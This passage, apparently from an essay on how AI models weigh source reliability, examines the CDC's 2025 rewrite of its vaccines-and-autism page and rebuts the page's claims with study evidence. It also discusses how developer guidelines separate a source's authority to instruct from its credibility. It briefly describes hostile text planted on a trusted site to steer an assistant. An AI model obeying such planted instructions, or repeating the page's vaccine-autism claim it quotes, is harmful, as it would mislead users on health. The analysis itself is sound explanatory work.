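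A single score can also hide differences in a source's reliability between topics. Suppose a gardening site is right in 190 of 200 statements about growing plants but only 4 of 10 about toxicity. Its overall score is 92%, so an assistant that relied on that score when asked whether a plant is poisonous to cats would trust the site far too much. Dong and colleagues could score a site separately for each type of fact, but ten statements are too few for a precise estimate. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts Hwang and colleagues' single score per source with reliability that depends on the question. It isn't always clear how much a record on one topic should count on another. Guan gives invented informants identical records and compares how much those records count when an informant attributes an event to a natural cause or a spiritual one. A smaller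 effect for spiritual causes doesn't count as a mistake in that test, because the test doesn't establish which explanation is true.

For the houseplant, cross-checking would probably favour the veterinary association, because many pages copy its list. Like source A, the unknown author would be marked down for disagreeing with the copies, whether or not the list is right. An assistant could estimate the author's record more fairly by checking claims on the author's page that don't depend on the list.

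## A health agency contradicts the research it once cited

A source's track record is a good guide only while the source keeps working the same way. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency's name and the page's address stayed the same, but the agency now disputed a conclusion it had defended for years.

### The old page and the new one

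In the earlier version of *Autism and Vaccines*, dated 30 December 2024, CDC wrote that studies "have shown that there is no link" between receiving vaccines and developing autism. It cited a 2013 study in which children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that prompt the body to make antibodies. It also cited a 2004 review by the Institute of Medicine, whose reports on vaccine safety US agencies often use. The reviewers concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a causal link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.

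The agency even described a result that seemed to suggest a link between vaccination and autism. A 2004 study of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine found that vaccination between the ages of two and three was slightly more common among children with autism. The researchers thought this was probably because special education programmes for preschoolers required vaccination.

The new version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research hasn't excluded a link with the vaccines given to infants. It also says health authorities have ignored studies that support a link. The CDC attributes the change to the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It also alleges that it and other federal agencies made the old statement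 to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

The CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long claimed that vaccines cause autism. In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, agency officials said that the department's political appointees devised the change without input from the relevant staff. The agency had previously made such changes only after consulting experts at two of its centres. Kennedy later told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. The Associated Press' *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism* (2025) noted that the new page cited no new research.

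The agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading stayed under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had cast the deciding committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation. Cassidy said Kennedy had promised not to remove such statements from the agency's website, according to KFF Health News. Because the heading contradicts the text below it, search software that passes short excerpts to an assistant could supply either answer, depending on which part it picked.

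Scientific bodies quickly rejected the new text. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies by researchers in seven countries since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people, had found no link. UCLA CART (2025), a university autism centre, called the new text "an unprecedented distortion of the state of knowledge". It added that rubella infection during pregnancy is one of the few known environmental causes of increased autism risk. The MMR vaccine protects against rubella, so it may prevent some cases of autism.

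The agency edited the page again in July 2026, adding that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism. Cassidy called the edit an act of good faith and agreed to support Erica Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the edit did not change the page's main claim. The page also still cited a hepatitis B vaccine study that a journal had retracted in May, according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The department had promised its own research into the causes of autism, but by mid-August that research had produced no evidence that vaccines were among them, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* (2026) reported.

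### Putting government first

Many models favour sources labelled as government over other sources when the content is equal. A reader who always followed that preference would have had the right answer on 18 November 2025 and switched to the wrong one the next day, although no study had changed. A reader who always trusted the latest version would have made the same mistake.

The rule also fails to give a single answer, because government sources disagreed. Another CDC page still read "Scientific studies and reviews continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism", according to The Washington Times (2025). Health officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii publicly rejected the change, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change* (2025). A rule that puts government first would need further rules for choosing between governments and between pages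 of the same agency.

Defenders of a ranking could reply that it only has to work most of the time, and that one bad page among thousands is a low error rate. That defence is fair when an assistant has only the label, but much weaker on a question as well studied as this one, where an assistant with search can easily find other evidence.

### Whether a record survives a change of procedure

The CDC's good record came from scientists who reviewed the evidence before the agency published a statement. A page published without this review still carries the CDC's name, but the agency's record is little evidence that the page is accurate. The problem resembles that of the hacked account, which keeps the reliability score its owner earned, except that the people who changed the CDC page had the legal power to do so.

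Readers often don't know whether a particular page went through the old procedure, and even a fairly small doubt about this removes much of the value of an excellent record. Suppose reviewed answers to yes-or-no questions are right 98% of the time and unreviewed ones are right half the time. A reader who is sure the agency reviewed an answer can multiply the odds in its favour by 49 (0.98/0.02). If there is a 10% chance that nobody reviewed it, the overall accuracy is 93.2% and the factor drops to about 14. With a 50% chance, accuracy is 74% and the factor is less than 3.

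The same reasoning shows how much the reversal should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance of a link between vaccines and autism. Under the old procedure, the agency's scientists might have had a 50% chance of reversing their position if the link were real and a 0.5% chance if it weren't. A reversal would then be 100 times as likely if there were a link, and it should raise the reader's estimate from 1% to about 50%. But Kennedy had argued for a link for years before he took office. Suppose there was a 90% chance he would order the change if the link were real and an 85% chance if it weren't. The estimate should then rise only from 1% to 1.06%.

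The department can argue that the earlier statement was weak evidence too, if officials kept it up to prevent vaccine hesitancy regardless of what the studies found. That motive is plausible, since a public health agency wants people to accept vaccines. But the old page cited research that anyone could look up, including work from outside the agency, so its conclusion didn't depend on the writer's motives.

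One researcher told The Transmitter, for the article *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, that most of the CDC's other autism pages were still accurate. An assistant could therefore trust a page that staff scientists wrote in 2023 about as much as before, but look for other support for vaccine pages that the agency changed after the new leadership arrived.

Later events make it harder to say how far the agency's old record still applies. *Gutting CDC* (Pitney, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency had 30% fewer employees in May 2026 than before the layoffs of early 2025. A smaller staff may review less, even if nobody interferes. The Senate confirmed Schwartz as director in August, after the agency had gone almost a year without a full-time leader (Cameron, 2026, *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed*). She could restore the old procedure,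 but readers would need to see that happen before they relied on it. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for information, and that some are writing their own.

### Agreement outside the agency

Agreement among other bodies is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and a layperson or an assistant can find it easily. But the dozens of statements that condemned the change are much weaker evidence than dozens of independent statements would be. For example, CBS News and FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) both quote the figure of 40 studies from the same American Academy of Pediatrics statement, so the two articles provide only one source for it.

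The studies behind the statements are more independent of each other. Research teams in different countries used different medical records and vaccination schedules, and not all of them depended on CDC funding. But most of the studies are observational, comparing children whose parents made different choices, so they could share a bias. For example, parents who notice early signs of autism might delay a vaccine, which would make vaccinated children look less likely to be autistic. A shared bias could account for all the results only if it hid a real effect in every country, whatever the local schedule.

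On the rewritten page, CDC acknowledges that federal and Institute of Medicine reviews found, "with a high strength of evidence", no association between the MMR vaccine and autism. CDC goes on to criticise the underlying studies, but this is the most telling agreement because, like an unfavourable result in a company-sponsored study, it goes against the writers' aims.

### Reading the studies

A reader who can follow the studies needs the agency's opinion much less, whether the agency says there is a link or denies it. On its new page, the agency makes three main arguments from those studies.

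The first claim is that nobody has ruled out a link. This is true in the sense that no study can show an effect to be exactly zero. Studies can only show that any effect must be small. Suppose a study follows 1.2 million children, half with high exposure to an ingredient and half with low exposure, and 1% are diagnosed with autism. With about 6,000 cases in each half, chance could hide a relative difference of only about 4%. Researchers still have to worry about bias, but in such a study "not ruled out" refers only to a very small possible effect.

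David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the new page to the argument that "you haven't proven that ghosts don't exist". As in Hahn and her colleagues' ghost example, the strength of the argument depends on how hard people have looked. If a good study would detect a worrying link 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, a study that finds nothing favours "no link" by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75 to 1. Three such studies with independent errors favour it by about 107 to 1. By the fortieth, the only remaining concern is errors that the studies share.

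The new page's second argument, about vaccines other than MMR, has some merit. The Institute of Medicine's 2012 report found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old page had cited the same report, but only for its finding that vaccines are very safe with rare exceptions. Researchers have studied most infant vaccines only as part of a group, by looking at an ingredient or at the total exposure from several vaccines. Those studies found no link. The evidence for MMR is therefore more direct than the evidence for each infant vaccine, and a careful answer could include this difference along with the fact that no good study has found a link with any of them.

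The new page cites a 2010 study to support its doubts about the hepatitis B vaccine. The study reported that boys who got the vaccine in their first month had three times the odds of autism. A federal review had included the study but judged the overall evidence insufficient. The study had only 31 autism cases, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Study linking autism and vaccines retracted*. Even if those cases had been split evenly between the two groups, chance alone could have doubled or halved the estimated odds. An independent statistical review led the journal to retract the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*. Neither author agreed with the decision.

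The third argument is about aluminium, which some vaccines contain in small amounts to strengthen the immune response. The new page cites a 2014 study that compared the rise in autism diagnoses with the rise in aluminium from the vaccination schedule. Many things rose over those years, including awareness of autism, and a comparison of national trends can't show whether the children who received more aluminium were the ones who became autistic.

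A Danish study from July 2025 used individual records for more than 1.2 million children and found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The new page also cites this study, but for a result in its supplementary material. Among children born between 2007 and 2018, each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. That result concerns one diagnosis, with few cases, in part of the study period. The journal's editor-in-chief pointed out that the secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 of them would still be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and roughly half of those would point towards harm.

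An assistant that looked up the citation would find the 67% figure where the page says it is. The page's writers misled by selecting one figure, much as the unknown author picked three favourable studies out of twenty, so a reader can see the problem only by reading the rest of the study. Kennedy ordered the rewrite, which relies on this one figure from the study. He had asked for the study to be retracted, and the editors refused, according to CIDRAP's *Aluminum in vaccines not linked to autism, other health problems, study finds*.

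On this question, the studies, the agreement of outside bodies and the track record (once adjusted for the change of procedure) all support the old conclusion. Only the label supports the new page, and it does so inconsistently.

### No test of the chatbots' answers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of chatbots' answers about vaccines and autism from before and after 19 November 2025. Researchers have tested whether chatbots will write health disinformation on request, including the claim that vaccines cause autism, but those tests measure safeguards, not which sources the chatbots rely on.

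The answers could easily have changed in some assistants and not in others. A model whose training ended before the change would have been trained on many copies of the old statement, both from the CDC's website and from texts that quoted it. It would probably repeat that statement if it answered without searching. If it did search, it might find the new page, which would contradict what it learned in training but come from a source it had learned to treat as reliable.

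A good test would be to ask each model the question three times: without a search, with the text of the new page under the CDC's name, and with the same text under an unknown blogger's name. The difference between the last two answers would show the effect of the label. Adding the Danish study to the context would show whether the model checks what the page leaves out. Researchers would also need to save the exact text they used, since the agency has already changed the page again.

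### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude's confidence in a belief should match the evidence and reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should also say when it is unsure, and should not express more or less confidence than it has.

A health agency's position is usually good evidence, especially for a reader who can't examine the research, and a calibrated model would give it a lot of weight. But under this rule, Claude doesn't treat official status as settling the matter. The rule doesn't specify how strong the contrary evidence has to be, which is the harder question.

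OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, is less direct. Under its 2025 editions, the assistant should focus on factual accuracy and fairly describe significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support. It should give each view attention in proportion to the evidence and express uncertainty where it matters. This guidance helps here only if the model can tell that the CDC's page, though official, has become less reliable on this subject.

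Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested questions. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on them and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. This reticence applies mainly when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

When a federal agency disputes the answer to a question, the question becomes politically contested, and an assistant that never mentioned the dispute would be leaving out something important. But the agency gave no new evidence for its new position, so it can't have made the evidence more ambiguous. If official disagreement were enough, any government could turn a settled question into an open one by editing a web page. Whether the state should require children to be vaccinated is different, because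 people who agree about every study can still disagree about how to weigh parents' freedom against the protection of other children.

### The right to instruct and the right to be believed

An assistant has to decide separately whether to do what a text tells it and whether to believe what the text reports. Developers handle the first decision mainly with a fixed order of authority. In both companies' documents, the company's own rules come first, and the business that builds a product on the model can usually limit the instructions users may give. Web pages and the output of software tools have no authority to give instructions, and both the Model Spec and the constitution treat any instructions inside them as information by default.

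The order of authority doesn't measure credibility. If a user asks for a reply in French, the assistant should comply, but the user's opinion about aluminium deserves only as much weight as the user's knowledge of it warrants. The Danish study can't instruct the assistant to do anything, yet it should count for far more than the user on this subject. The constitution's advice to trust established programming tools and doubt low-quality websites is about credibility, and it applies even though neither source may give orders.

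Confusing authority with credibility can cause mistakes. If an assistant believed every source with authority, a company could make it assert falsehoods by writing them into its instructions. If it obeyed every credible source, a hacker could control it by adding a line to a respected medical site. A page that tells AI systems to disregard other sources also gives careful readers a reason to trust it less.

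Suppose the CDC built an assistant on one of these models. The agency could legitimately instruct it to discuss only agency guidance, and the assistant could accurately say that the agency considers the old statement unsupported. But the instruction wouldn't make the agency right, and the assistant couldn't honestly present the agency's claim as its own conclusion if it judged the evidence to be against it.

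Government does have special standing on questions that its own decisions settle. If a parent asks which vaccines the CDC currently recommends, the agency's schedule is the answer, even if every paediatrician in the country disagrees with it. On 10 August 2026, President Trump signed an order to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines. An assistant has to take account of such an order when it describes official recommendations, but the order is not evidence about what causes autism. A CDC web page can therefore be the best source on which vaccines are recommended and still be a poor source on the causes of autism.

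### One error and many users

The most serious objection to letting assistants overrule official bodies is the number of people they advise. In a tracking poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, a third of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. A doctor who wrongly rejects official advice harms some of her own patients, but a widely used model that does so can give the same wrong answer to millions of people in a week. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its constitution, noting that every copy of a model has the same parameters and so tends to repeat the same mistakes.

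Official bodies also have safeguards that a model lacks, because people can challenge their decisions in public, as Cassidy did, and courts can block those decisions. KFF reports that a federal judge temporarily suspended the appointments of 13 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and put recent changes to the childhood schedule on hold. Users of a chatbot have no court to appeal to and may never learn that it has departed from official advice.

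But uniform deference can spread a single error just as widely, because it too gives everyone the same answer. If every assistant had repeated whatever the CDC's page said, all of them would have changed their answers on 19 November because of one man's order. Deference would also make official pages more tempting to control, since whoever edited them could reach people who never visit the site.

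Whether deferring to an official body or overruling it causes fewer errors depends on how often an assistant is right when the two disagree. If the assistant is right in 90 out of 100 such cases, always deferring produces 90 errors and always overruling produces 10. If it is right in only 30, deferring is better. Nobody has measured this rate across a fair sample of questions, and it probably varies a lot by subject. An assistant whose argument contradicts every health agency in the world should assume that it has missed something.

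An assistant doesn't need that kind of confidence in the autism case, because rejecting the new page means agreeing with most other medical bodies and with what the CDC's own scientists wrote before the change. A sensible policy would require much more evidence for departing from many independent official bodies than from one that stands alone. The assistant can also limit the damage from its mistakes by telling users when it disagrees with an official source and why, so that they can check.

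If a parent asks about MMR, the assistant could then say that large studies in several countries have found no link with autism. It could add that since November 2025 the CDC has disputed the broader claim that vaccines don't cause autism, without citing new research. It could link to both the Danish study and the agency's page, and suggest that the parent take any remaining worry to the child's doctor. The assistant should open the CDC page before describing it, since the wording may have changed again.
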